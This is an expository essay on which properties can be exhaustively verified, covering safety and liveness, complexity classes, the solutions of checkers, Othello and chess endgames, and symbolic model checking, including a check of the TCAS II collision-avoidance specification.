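# Which AI safety properties could ever be exhaustively verified

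## What does it mean to check a property exhaustively?

Exhaustive verification means establishing that a precise statement about a system holds in every case within a stated range. Chip designers do this routinely for parts of their circuits, and programmers have done it for selected pieces of software. Game researchers have done it for checkers and for chess endgames with few pieces. More recently, people have adapted the methods to neural networks, the trained functions at the core of current AI systems. Exhaustive verification is attractive for AI safety because tests show only how a system behaved on the cases somebody tried, and much of the worry about capable AI systems concerns cases that nobody tried. Whether anything stronger than testing is possible depends heavily on the property.

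Here, a system is anything that turns inputs into behaviour by definite rules, such as a circuit, a program, a neural network, or a robot together with its controller. An input is whatever arrives from outside, such as a number, an image or a typed request. The system's state is everything about it at one moment that affects what it can do next. A program's state is the contents of its memory plus its current position in the code. The set of all states a system can be in is its state space. Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states, so 300 bits, about enough to store forty letters, allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists use the term "state-space explosion" for this exponential growth as components or variables are added.

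A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), a survey of methods for neural networks, writes it as a precondition that picks out certain inputs and a postcondition that the output must meet for every one of them. A verifier is a program that takes a system and a specification and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches the right yes or no. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Kwiatkowska and Zhang note that incomplete methods scale better because they replace the exact system with an approximation that is easier to analyse. An "unknown" from such a method may mean that the property fails, or only that the approximation was too coarse.

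### Safety and liveness

"Safety" has a technical meaning in this field that only partly overlaps with the everyday one. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops just repeats its last state) and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set. A safety property stipulates that some bad thing never happens. Formally, any run that violates the property has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy the property. A liveness property stipulates that some good thing eventually happens. Formally, every finite stretch has at least one continuation that satisfies the property. Termination is the standard example, because however long a program has been running, it might still stop.

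A finite run can therefore refute a safety property but never a liveness property. "The agent never deletes a file outside its own folder" is a safety property, and a single log entry can refute it. "After someone presses stop, the agent eventually halts" is a liveness property, and an agent that is still running a year later has not violated it. Nobody would be content with that guarantee, so people usually add a deadline. "After someone presses stop, the agent halts within ten steps" is a safety property, because an eleventh step refutes it. Many properties that sound like liveness properties become safety properties once people state how long they are prepared to wait.

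The distinction matters to verification because the two kinds of property are proved differently. To prove a safety property, one looks for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. If the invariant rules out the bad thing, the bad thing never happens. To prove a liveness property, one looks for a quantity, such as a non-negative whole number, that falls at every step until the good thing has happened. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a calculation is fully correct if it never stops with a wrong answer (safety) and it eventually stops (liveness).

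The technical definition of a safety property does not involve harm, so "the program never prints the letter q" qualifies. An idle machine satisfies almost all such prohibitions but is useless, as the newsletter Computer Things points out. The everyday sense of safety is closer to the aim Kwiatkowska and Zhang give for safety assurance, which is to prevent hazards or minimise their probability. Probability fits awkwardly into the formal scheme. For example, "fewer than one trip in a million ends in a crash" is not a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because no one can judge it one run at a time.

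### Three ways to cover every case

The most direct way to cover every case is to list them and try each. This requires no understanding of how the system works, and over a finite range it amounts to a proof. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives the example of a function with finitely many inputs that somebody runs on all of them. Dijkstra's remark in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show ...", is therefore too strong if read literally. Dijkstra knew about this exception, and his objection was that there were too many cases to try. His university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers, which makes $2^{54}$ possible multiplications. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years.

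Another way is to divide the cases into groups and check each group with a single argument. Dijkstra gives a small example with two numbers, r and d, where r is at least 0 and less than d. A program halves d exactly and then, if the new d is no greater than r, subtracts it from r. After the halving, every pair of numbers that met the starting condition falls into one of two groups. Either r is already less than the new d, and the program leaves it alone, or r is at least the new d but less than twice the new d, and the subtraction brings it below the new d. In both groups, r is again at least 0 and less than d.

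The third way is to prove a general statement. In Dijkstra's example, the relation between r and d is an invariant, meaning that one round of the two steps preserves it. By mathematical induction, any number of rounds also preserves it, so the number need not be known in advance. In practice the three ways overlap, and most serious verification uses more than one.

A tester who samples treats the system as a closed box, tries as many cases as time allows and hopes the rest are similar. A million random multiplications on Dijkstra's machine would have covered about one case in 18 billion. Such a sample supports statistical assurance, a bound on how often the system fails that is valid only for the conditions sampled. It cannot rule out a rare failure, and small chances of error add up across a large program. Dijkstra observed that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the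 chance that the whole program is correct is something like $p^N$. With a thousand components, each 99.9 per cent likely to be correct, that is about 37 per cent. He concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use the system's internal structure, and that designers should therefore build systems whose structure permits one. This matters for neural networks because their internal structure comes from training, and nobody chose it with a proof in mind.

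### An example with two numbers

The common 32-bit format for fractional numbers has 4,278,190,080 ordinary values. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single Precision* (Zimmermann, 2020) tested the one-input functions of two mathematical libraries on all of those values, comparing the results with those of a reference library that guarantees correct rounding. At a billion checks a second, testing one function takes a little over four seconds. Zimmermann had to leave out the power function, which raises one number to the power of another, because two 32-bit inputs give $2^{64}$ combinations, about 18 quintillion. Checking them all at the same speed would take about 584 years.

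That figure is for one processor working at one speed, and it can be reduced. Lefèvre, Ly and Zimmermann, in *Computing hard-to-round cases of sin, cos, tan in double precision*, set out to find every 64-bit input whose true sine falls so close to a boundary between two roundings that software may round it the wrong way. They covered all the positive values from $2^{10}$ up, more than four quintillion of them, in under two weeks on up to 16 machines with 256 cores each. They replaced the ordinary high-precision check, which takes on the order of 10,000 processor cycles per input, with three additions and a comparison, and proved that this shortcut misses nothing. Even so, listing every case soon becomes infeasible, because two 64-bit inputs give $2^{128}$ combinations, $2^{64}$ times as many as one input.

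A short proof can establish a property for every input without testing each one. Suppose a function finds the midpoint of two whole numbers, each between 0 and 4,294,967,295, the range that 32 bits allow. The specification is that the result is never below the smaller number, lo, or above the larger, hi. The function computes lo + (hi − lo)/2, rounding the half down. The difference hi − lo is not negative, and it fits in 32 bits because hi does. Half of it, rounded down, lies between 0 and hi − lo, so adding lo gives a number between lo and hi. This proves the specification for all $2^{64}$ pairs, and the same proof works for thousand-bit numbers if the range is changed to match.

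The more natural formula, (a + b)/2, is wrong. If both numbers are three billion, their sum is six billion, which does not fit in 32 bits. The machine drops the overflow and keeps 1,705,032,704, so the formula gives a midpoint of 852,516,352 instead of three billion. About half of all pairs overflow, so random tests over the whole range would quickly expose the error. But a tester who assumed nobody would use numbers above two billion, and sampled only below that limit, could test for centuries without seeing a failure.

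### Finding and checking

The midpoint proof may take some thought to find, but a reader can check it in half a minute. An object like this, which is hard to find but easy to check and whose validity implies the property, is called a certificate. Proofs are certificates, and so are invariants. To check an invariant, it is enough to confirm that it holds in the starting states and that it still holds after a single step from an arbitrary state that satisfies it.

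Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. By convention, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, and P is the class of yes-or-no problems with efficient algorithms. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check efficiently. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) illustrates NP with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given a list of 300 names, a computer can check it by looking up 44,850 friendships. Nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and even among a thousand people there are more than $10^{260}$ such groups.

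coNP is the mirror image, the class in which every "no" has an efficiently checkable certificate. Many verification questions belong here. If the question is whether every input satisfies the specification, one bad input is a certificate that the answer is no. A "yes" means that no bad input exists, and nobody knows a way to give short certificates for such absences in general, though particular cases, like the midpoint function, may have them.

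PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, however long it takes. EXPTIME contains those it can solve in exponential time, and the hardest of these provably have no efficient algorithm. P lies inside both NP and coNP, which both lie inside PSPACE, which lies inside EXPTIME. Undecidable problems lie outside all these classes, because no algorithm can answer every instance correctly, even with unlimited time and memory. The classic example is whether an arbitrary program ever stops. A verifier for an undecidable question can be sound but not complete. "NP-hard" means at least as hard as everything in NP, and "NP-complete" means NP-hard and also in NP, which is unrelated to whether a verifier is complete. All these labels describe a problem's worst instances, and the instance an engineer needs to solve may be much easier.

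Nobody has proved that the hardest problems in NP lack efficient algorithms, though the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that they lack them at 96 per cent. One such problem, 3-SAT, is the task of deciding whether some setting of n yes-or-no variables meets a list of conditions on three variables each. It matters to verification because tools often translate "is there a bad input?" into a question of this form. A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that the time required to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially in n. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. OpenAI produced a refutation as well. The refutations have had no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated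 that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could hold a larger input.

### Which property, over which range, relative to which model

To understand what it means that a system "is verified", we need to know which property the proof establishes. The specification of the midpoint function above is too weak, because a function that always returns a also satisfies it. The same problem arises with proof assistants such as Lean, which check every step of a formal proof. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries less about bugs in Lean than about people translating a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that Lean confirms a different theorem from the one they intended.

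The range matters as much. The faulty formula (a + b)/2 is correct for every pair of numbers up to two billion, and a claim that states this limit would be true and possibly useful. The claim becomes false when someone repeats it without the limit.

A proof also depends on its model of the machine. In ordinary arithmetic, (a + b)/2 always lies between a and b, but the proof assumes numbers of unlimited size, and on a 32-bit machine a + b can overflow. For an AI system that acts on its surroundings, the model must describe those surroundings too, which is much harder than describing a processor. The checker, the specification and the model of the machine or world form the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to show that the real system has the intended property. Checking every case by plain listing also has a trusted base. Lefèvre and colleagues report that an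 earlier, supposedly exhaustive search through the smaller inputs of the sine function missed three hard cases because Zimmermann had used the search software incorrectly.

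## How were checkers and chess endgames solved, and how fast does the cost grow?

In chess, checkers and Othello, both players see the whole board and nothing depends on chance. Every position therefore has a definite value, which is whether the player to move wins, loses or draws with perfect play on both sides. Solving a game means establishing that value with certainty, so it is a form of exhaustive verification. *Solving Checkers*, by Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, uses a three-level scale that the computer scientist Victor Allis drew up in 1994.

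An ultra-weak solution gives the value of the starting position but no way of achieving it. Hex is the usual example. Two players take turns placing stones, each trying to link two opposite sides of the board. An extra stone never hurts its owner, so if the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place one stone anywhere and then follow that strategy to win. Both players can't have a winning strategy, and draws are impossible, so the first player must have one. This argument works for boards of every size, but nobody knows a winning strategy for large ones.

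A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves the value from the starting position against any opponent. A strong solution has a strategy for every position that can arise, including those that follow a mistake. Both definitions require the strategy to run on reasonable computing resources. Without that condition, chess would already count as solved, because a program that follows every line of play to its end would play perfectly given enough time.

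For a drawn game, a weak solution proves that the program never loses, which is a safety property. The invariant is that the position is at least a draw for the program, and it must hold after every legal move by the opponent and the program's reply. Playing very well does not guarantee this. By 1996 Chinook, written by Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta, was stronger than any human checkers player, but it could still lose. Strong Go programs have lost to opponents who play in unusual ways.

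### Working backwards from the end

The standard way to solve endgames is retrograde analysis, which starts from finished games and works backwards to earlier positions. Richard Bellman conceived the idea in 1965, according to *Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq*. The analysis produces a tablebase, which stores the outcome under perfect play for every position with at most a given number of pieces.

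For the chess ending in which White has a king and a rook and Black has only a king, Hurd, in *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases*, counts 223,944 legal positions with Black to move and 175,168 with White to move. To solve the ending, a program lists them all and marks every checkmate as lost for Black. It then marks a position with White to move as won if at least one move leads to a position marked as lost for Black, since White can choose that move. Next it marks a position with Black to move as lost if Black can move but every move leads to a position marked as won for White. The program repeats these two steps until nothing changes.

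In this ending, the marks eventually cover every position with White to move and 201,700 of those with Black to move, and White never needs more than 16 moves to win. The other 22,244 positions with Black to move are draws, because Black can take the rook at once or has no legal move. In larger endings too, Black can avoid losing from any unmarked position by staying among the unmarked positions. White cannot move from an unmarked position to a marked one, and Black always has a move to another unmarked position unless the game has already ended in a draw.

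The method visits every position but never looks more than one move ahead, so a long win only requires more rounds. revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* describes a seven-piece chess ending in which Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves (single moves by one player) before White makes a winning capture. No forward search from that position could try every line to that depth.

Stopping when nothing changes could be premature. With a queen and a rook against a bare king, White can always mate within six moves, and the marks stop changing after that. But a capture can turn this ending into rook against king, where mate may take 16 moves, so a new win could in principle appear after several rounds with no change. Hurd had to continue to 16 moves before the proof assistant would accept that the six-move answer was complete.

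### The checkers proof

Checkers has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ positions, far too many to put in a table. In 2007, 18 years after starting, Schaeffer's team announced a weak solution, which showed that the game is a draw with perfect play. They built a database backwards from the end of the game and searched forwards from the start until the search reached positions in the database.

Captured pieces never return in checkers, so a position with nine pieces can lead only to positions with nine or fewer, and the team could finish the database for each number of pieces before starting the next. *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases* (Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, 2004) describes how the team divided the work further by ordering positions by the number of kings and by how far each side's leading piece had advanced. This was possible because kings never turn back into ordinary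 pieces and ordinary pieces move only forwards. It cut the largest single computation to 171 billion positions.

By 2005 the database covered all of the roughly 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. It stored only whether each was a win, loss or draw, and compression reduced it to 237 gigabytes. The team had taken seven years, ending in 1996, to compute the part with up to eight pieces, but faster computers let them repeat it in a month in 2001. The finished database still held less than one ten-millionth of all checkers positions.

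The forward search could skip most of the rest because it had to prove only a weak solution. If each position offers $b$ moves and a game lasts $d$ half-moves, there are about $b^d$ lines of play. But to prove that one side can at least draw, the search needs to find only one good move for that side at each turn, though it must consider every move by the other side. In the best case this leaves about $b^{d/2}$ lines. A search can approach that figure only if it tries good moves first, so a strong playing program helps.

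To show that checkers is a draw, the team had to prove that Black can avoid losing and that White can too. Black moves first and has seven possible opening moves. For the first proof, the team chose one of these moves and analyzed all seven White replies. For the second, they had to analyze all seven opening moves but needed only one White reply to each that avoids a loss. In total, they had to solve 19 of the roughly 300 possible three-move openings.

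The search examined about $10^{14}$ positions. Searching forwards without a database would have required examining about $10^{21}$, an estimate the team called unreasonably optimistic, and a database for the whole game would have needed $5 \times 10^{20}$ entries. Combining the methods works so well because checkers players must capture when they can, so pieces disappear quickly, and the search can stop following a line of play as soon as ten are left.

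Chinook's scores guided the search but were not part of the final proof. At first, the program managing the proof treated any position with a sufficiently lopsided score as decided. Once it had a proof on that assumption, it raised the threshold and proved the positions that no longer met it, repeating this until no assumptions remained. Schaeffer and colleagues report that turning likely results into proven ones took the vast majority of the effort, even for positions that experts would call finished. A losing player can throw away pieces for no reason, and the proof has to answer those moves too.

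### Othello

Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, used a forward search to show that Othello, like checkers, is a draw under perfect play. Othello has about $10^{28}$ positions, 20 million times as many as checkers. Players add pieces to the board instead of removing them, so there is no small set of late positions to store in a table. Takizawa first listed 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares and had a strong program, Edax, estimate the result of each. He then picked 2,587 of them such that, if the estimates for those were all correct, the game had to be a draw.

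Proving the predictions required exact results for 1,505,367,525 positions with 36 empty squares. To get them, Edax searched about $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ positions, or roughly one for every 6.5 billion positions in the game. Much of the work again went into positions where one side was clearly ahead. Takizawa concluded that a solution can't skip positions just because one side's advantage exceeds some threshold.

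Whether this is a weak solution depends on what counts as reasonable computing resources. Takizawa's program takes its opening moves from a table and then uses Edax, which needs a lot of computation for some borderline positions with 36 empty squares. He describes the result as "just above the criteria" for a weak solution. The program will never lose, but it may miss a win if the opponent blunders. The checkers proof has the same limitation.

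### What each extra chess piece costs

Chess endings show how fast a strong solution grows as pieces are added. Kryukov's *Number of Unique Legal Positions (NULP) in chess endgames* gives exact counts of legal positions for up to eight pieces, including the kings and treating mirror images as one. The file sizes below come from several formats. *Nalimov Chess Endgame Tablebases* lists sizes for five and six pieces in a format that records the distance to mate. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* puts the seven-piece Lomonosov tables of 2012 at around 140 terabytes. Ronald de Man's Syzygy format is much more compact.

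| Pieces | Legal positions | Growth | Older formats | Syzygy format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25,912,594,054 | | 7 GB (3 to 5 pieces) | |
| 6 | 3,787,154,440,416 | × 146 | 1.15 TB | |
| 7 | 423,836,835,667,331 | × 112 | 140 TB | 18.4 TB |
| 8 | 38,176,306,877,748,245 | × 90 | | 1,500 to 2,000 TB (estimate) |

Adding an eighth piece multiplies the number of chess positions by roughly 95. The new piece can be any of ten kinds (five types in two colours) on any of about 57 free squares, which gives 570 possibilities. This counts each position six times, because any of the six pieces other than the kings could be the new one, so dividing 570 by six gives the factor. By the same reasoning, a ninth piece would multiply the total by about 80. The factor shrinks slowly, but a game starts with 32 pieces. Kryukov cites an upper bound of about $10^{46.7}$ positions for the whole of chess, about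 $10^{30}$ times the eight-piece total.

Better engineering reduces the resources each set needs but doesn't change this pattern. The Syzygy tables use about 0.35 bits per position, and their seven-piece set is between seven and eight times smaller than the Lomonosov one. An eighth piece multiplies the number of positions by 90, so even two successive reductions of that size would not offset it. revoof reports that the seven-piece set took five months to compute in 2018 on two machines, one of which could run 384 threads at once.

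Only part of a full eight-piece set exists so far. In February 2026 the free chess site Lichess put online 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes) of tables that the physicist Marc Bourzutschky had computed. According to Lichess' *Op1*, the tables cover positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file, apart from some very lopsided ones. Neither pawn can become a queen or another piece until one side makes a capture. Each move therefore leads either to another position of the same type or, after a capture, to a seven-piece position that is already in the tables.

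Without that property, leaving positions out is risky. To solve every ending with a rook and three pawns against a rook and one pawn, a generator needs the results for 175 other eight-piece endings that promotions can produce. If it assumes that pawns always become queens, it needs only eight, but it gets some positions wrong. Bourzutschky avoided this problem in the Lichess tables by choosing a range of positions that a game could not leave undetected. The tables contain about $5 \times 10^{14}$ positions, or 1.3 per cent of all eight-piece positions, but they cover about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach.

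The estimates for a complete eight-piece set come from a developers' forum. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, de Man, posting as syzygy, announced a new program in May 2026 that can in principle build the tables on ordinary hardware. He expects the full set of 2,520 tables to take up 1.5 to 2 petabytes. Of these tables, 792 contain exactly one pawn, and the largest of those might take about a month each to build. If all 792 took a month, a single machine would need 66 years to build them.

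Koistinen (2026), another developer in the same discussion, hoped to compute everything in about three years with 150 large hard drives, and was willing to pay for storing the result. De Man thought the assumed speed was "way too optimistic". The work does divide well, though, because once the tables without pawns exist, a hundred machines working independently could build the one-pawn tables in about eight months. De Man thinks the real problem is finding somebody to host 2 petabytes.

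### Who checks the checker?

All these results depend on computations too long for any human to follow. While building the checkers database, Schaeffer and colleagues had a faulty processor, bad memory, a disk crash and network errors. At least once a month, a file was corrupted during copying. They attached a checksum, a short number computed from the data, to every block of 1,024 bytes, which also exposed a subtle bug in their program. They spent about 40 per cent of the computing time checking finished results against one another.

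In 2001 Gil Dodgen and Ed Trice independently computed the eight-piece checkers database, and their results disagreed with Chinook's for some seven-piece positions. Chinook's database turned out to have a few thousand errors, although it had passed all of the Chinook team's tests.

A table can be consistent and still be wrong if its errors agree with one another. Suppose position A is labeled a win because it leads to B, and B is labeled a loss because its only move leads back to A. The labels are consistent, but the players would alternate between A and B forever, and the true result could be a draw. A table that also records the number of moves to the win rules this out, because that number would have to fall with every move. The checkers database left these numbers out to save space.

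Schaeffer's team also argued that a stray error would be very unlikely to change the final result, since it would have to survive dozens of moves at which the players could choose something else. This argument is reasonable for random hardware faults, and Takizawa makes a similar one about Othello. It is less reassuring about mistakes in the method, which can affect many positions in the same way. Repetition in checkers could have caused such a mistake. A repeated position counts as a draw, so the value of a position can depend on the moves that led to it. A program that stores the value and reuses it when different moves lead to the same position may record a false draw. The team had to develop a new algorithm to handle this.

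Hurd and Haworth's *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations* collects errors of this kind in endgame tables. One chess generator missed positions in certain endings that were already checkmate, and the mistake spread to 35 of its five-piece tables. Nobody had found an error in the widely used Nalimov tables, but their checking program shared 80 per cent of its code with the program that had generated them, so it could have missed a bug in the shared code.

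In 2005 Hurd tried the stricter approach of proving that the tables follow from the laws of chess. He wrote the laws, without pawns and castling, as about 60 definitions in the proof assistant HOL4, keeping them close to the official handbook so that a reader could compare the two. He had to state that every piece stands on the board, because otherwise the definitions would have described chess on an infinite board.

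Tens of millions of positions were too many to list inside a proof, so Hurd represented sets of them with binary decision diagrams, a compact data structure also used to solve Connect Four. He then used HOL4 to prove one theorem for each combination of pieces, specifying which positions White can win and within how many moves. Covering all endings with up to four pieces and no pawns took 18,540 seconds, a little over five hours, and 82.7 million elementary steps of logic.

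The trusted base of Hurd's result is much smaller than that of an ordinary tablebase. It contains the core of HOL4, the definitions of the laws and the decision diagram software, whose answers HOL4 accepted without proof. However, the result covers smaller endings than ordinary tables, which already covered all endings with five pieces. Hurd and Haworth suggest instead proving that the program that generates a table can produce only correct entries. Such a proof need not grow with the table, and *Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq* pursues this idea in the proof assistant now called Rocq. The program would still have to run on a real machine, where faulty memory chips like Schaeffer's would be as much of a problem as before.

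Independent recomputation remains the most practical check for large tables. One of de Man's first eight-piece tables, for four knights against two rooks, exactly matched the statistics of Bourzutschky's earlier version. Two separate programs are unlikely to contain the same bug, though both could be based on the same misunderstanding of the rules.

### What games supply for free

Such misunderstandings are rare because the rules of chess are written down and complete. They are an exact world model, since nothing can happen that they do not allow. The proof can cover every legal move, so it does not have to predict the opponent. For a robot or a software agent, somebody would have to write the rules, and the surroundings might not follow them.

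The board is also finite, and in checkers and chess the irreversible moves put the positions in a useful order. Chess as a whole is still too large for the method, and on boards of unlimited size chess and checkers are among the hardest problems in EXPTIME. But nobody has to argue about which positions to include. De Man's tables contain some that cannot arise in a legal game, such as one where two knights give check at once. These extra positions waste a little space but do no harm, because a result that holds for every position in a table also holds for the legal ones.

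Finally, players agree on what counts as winning and losing, so the specification is rarely disputed, though it can still omit something people care about. For example, *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes how a program that plays the game from a strong solution treats all draws as equally good, so it tends to drift into positions where an imperfect player would be one small mistake away from losing.

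## How does model checking cover more states than it can list?

Engineers have to write down the rules of a circuit or communication protocol before they can check it. They can write them as a transition system, which consists of a set of states, the states in which the system can start, and a relation that determines which states can follow which. Model checking automatically checks every reachable state of such a model against a specification. In *Model Checking*, Clarke dates the idea to the early 1980s, when he and his students Emerson and Sistla proposed it for concurrent programs, whose parts run at the same time. Queille and Sifakis in Grenoble independently developed a similar technique.

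Suppose two programs share a printer, and each is idle, waiting or printing. A waiting program may start printing only if the other is not printing. Together the programs have nine combinations of states. If both start idle, they can reach every combination except the one in which both print, so the model satisfies "the programs never print at the same time". It does not satisfy "a waiting program eventually prints", because the first program can print, go idle, wait and print again forever while the second keeps waiting. A model checker can refute this liveness property, though no finite log could, because in a finite model it only has to find a loop that the system could repeat forever.

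Engineers write such specifications in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary true-or-false statements. *Model Checking Large Software Specifications* (Chan, Anderson and colleagues, 1998) uses a version in which A means "on every path", E means "on some path", G means "at every state along it" and F means "at some state along it". AG safe means that every reachable state is safe, and AG (request → AF response) means that every request eventually gets a response. AG EF restart means that a restart remains possible from every reachable state. No single run can show whether that is true, so it is not a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense.

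To check AG safe, a model checker can search backwards. It starts with the set of unsafe states, adds every state that can lead into the set in one step, and repeats until the set stops growing. If the final set contains no starting state, the property holds, and the states outside the set form an invariant that rules out the unsafe ones. If the set contains a starting state, the checker returns a counterexample, a path from that state to an unsafe one.

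A system of thirty components with five possible states each has $5^{30}$ combined states, or about $9 \times 10^{20}$. Visiting them all at a billion a second would take almost 30,000 years, and each additional component would multiply that time by five. *Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) put the limit for programs that listed states one at a time at about $10^8$ reachable states. The method it introduced handled models with more than $10^{20}$.

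### Diagrams instead of lists

Burch and colleagues stored sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts for deciding whether a string of bits belongs to a set. Each node tests one bit, and the result determines which of two arrows to follow. The arrows lead to one of two leaves, "in the set" or "not in the set". Every path tests the bits in the same order. The diagram keeps only one copy of identical parts and leaves out any test whose result makes no difference.

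The set of 70-bit strings with an even number of ones has $2^{69}$ members, about $6 \times 10^{20}$, and a plain list of them would fill about five billion terabytes. The diagram starts with one node that tests the first bit. After that, all that matters about the bits already read is whether they contain an even or an odd number of ones, so two nodes are enough for each of the other 69 bits. With the two leaves, that makes 1 + 2 × 69 + 2 = 141 nodes.

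A model checker can search using these diagrams without listing the states they represent. It stores the transition relation as another diagram, whose bits describe a state and a possible next state. It can combine this diagram with the one for a set of states to find, in a single operation, every state that leads into the set, however many there are. *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* (Bryant, 1992) describes the algorithms for such operations. Once the order of the bits is fixed, each set has exactly one diagram, so the checker can detect that the search has finished when two successive diagrams are the same.

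This method scales poorly to multiplication. Bryant proved in 1991 that the diagram for the middle bit of a product grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever the order of the bits. Bryant's slides, also titled *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, give 40,563,945 nodes for all the outputs of a 16-bit multiplier. The diagram is so large because nearly every bit of one number affects what nearly every bit of the other contributes to the product, so there is no short summary of the bits already read. A computer could instead try all of the roughly 4.3 billion pairs of 16-bit numbers in a few seconds.

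The size of a diagram thus depends much more on how regular the set is than on how many members it has. Almost every set lacks a small diagram, because there are $2^{2^{70}}$ sets of 70-bit strings and far fewer diagrams of any manageable size. The method works in practice because people don't build systems at random. Burch and colleagues observe that systems with many components often have a regular structure, which suggests that their state spaces will be regular too.

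### Other kinds of structure

Partial-order reduction exploits independence between components. If ten programs each take one step and no step affects another, the steps can happen in 3,628,800 different orders and pass through 1,024 different states, but every order ends in the same state. If the specification doesn't depend on the states in between, a checker can follow a single order, which passes through 11 states. Burch and colleagues point out that this helps only with components that act one at a time, not with a circuit whose parts all change at each clock tick.

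Bounded model checking gives up on runs of unlimited length. Let $I$ describe the starting states, $T$ the transitions and $B$ the unsafe states. The system can reach an unsafe state in exactly $k$ steps if some choice of states makes this formula true:

$$I(s_0) \wedge T(s_0, s_1) \wedge \dots \wedge T(s_{k-1}, s_k) \wedge B(s_k)$$

The checker passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program for problems like 3-SAT. A solution gives a counterexample step by step. Solvers can often solve formulas with far too many settings to try individually, because each choice they make forces many others. The method is good at finding bugs that appear after a few steps. But if the solver finds no counterexample for any $k$ up to 50, the system could still fail at step 51. Ruling that out requires a further argument, such as a proof that every reachable state can be reached within 50 steps.

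A third method is to discard details that don't affect the property. The checker groups states together and assumes that one group can lead to another if any state in the first can lead to any state in the second. This may add behaviour but never removes any, so if the simplified model has no path to an unsafe state, neither does the original. If the simplified model does have such a path, the checker tries to follow it in the original. If it succeeds, the path is a real counterexample. Otherwise, the checker splits the group that made the false path possible and starts again.

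For example, suppose a program keeps adding 2 to a 64-bit counter that starts at 0, and fails if the counter ever reaches 7. A model that ignores the counter's value allows it to jump from 0 to 7, which the real program can't do. Splitting all $2^{64}$ values into two groups, even and odd, removes this false counterexample and completes the proof, because adding 2 to an even number gives an even number.

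This kind of simplification can safely be used to check that something never happens, but not that something remains possible. Chan and colleagues warn that checking formulas like AG EF restart (a restart is always reachable) on their simplified model would be unsound, since the path to a restart might exist only in that model. The same problem applies to the claim that a machine can always be shut down.

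### A collision-avoidance system for aircraft

Chan and colleagues checked TCAS II, which the US Federal Aviation Administration requires on most commercial aircraft entering US airspace. When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS II advises the pilot to climb, descend, or change the rate of climb or descent. The team translated about 30 per cent of its 400-page specification, mainly from a March 1993 draft, into the language of a model checker called SMV. They concentrated on the part that combines the advice about individual aircraft into one instruction for the pilot. They modelled only one other aircraft, although TCAS II can track 30.

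The model had 227 yes-or-no variables and about $1.4 \times 10^{65}$ states, of which at least $9.6 \times 10^{56}$ were reachable. Each check took less than seven minutes on a workstation with 128 megabytes of memory.

| Property | Result | Seconds | Diagram nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting transitions never occur together (earlier draft) | False | 387 | 717,275 |
| The cases that define the displayed climb rate never overlap | False alarm | 290 | 387,167 |
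| Every round of processing ends | True | 58 | 142,937 |
| No "descend" advice below 1,000 feet | True | 167 | 429,983 |
| No "increase descent" advice below 1,450 feet | False | 194 | 282,694 |
| With "climb" advice, the display shows a climb of at least 1,500 feet a minute | False | 326 | 376,716 |

Other researchers had already found the conflicting transitions, and a later draft had removed them. The failure at 1,450 feet came from a typing error, > instead of ≤, which the team had noticed while translating the document. As far as the team knew, the last failure was new. If TCAS II advised a pilot to descend, then to descend faster, and then changed its advice to "climb", the display could still show a target descent rate of at least 1,500 feet a minute.

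The false alarm arose because the team had left the part that tracks the other aircraft almost unconstrained. In the counterexample, that part switched from "increase climb" to "increase descent" in one step, which the full specification forbids. Once the team added this restriction, the counterexample disappeared. The team had carried out the same cycle of simplifying and refining by hand.

The work also shows how little the number of states matters. At first the team could use only 4 bits for altitudes and 3 for climb rates, and a single extra bit sometimes raised the checking time from ten minutes to more than ten hours. Part of the problem was that SMV put all the bits of one number before all the bits of the next. With this order, a diagram that tests whether two 15-bit numbers are equal has to keep track of the entire first number, which takes about 98,000 nodes. If the bits of the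 two numbers alternate, the diagram can compare one pair at a time and needs only 47 nodes. With the bits interleaved, the team could use 15 bits for altitudes and 13 for climb rates. The state space grew from about $10^{40}$ to $10^{65}$, but the running time and the number of nodes less than tripled.

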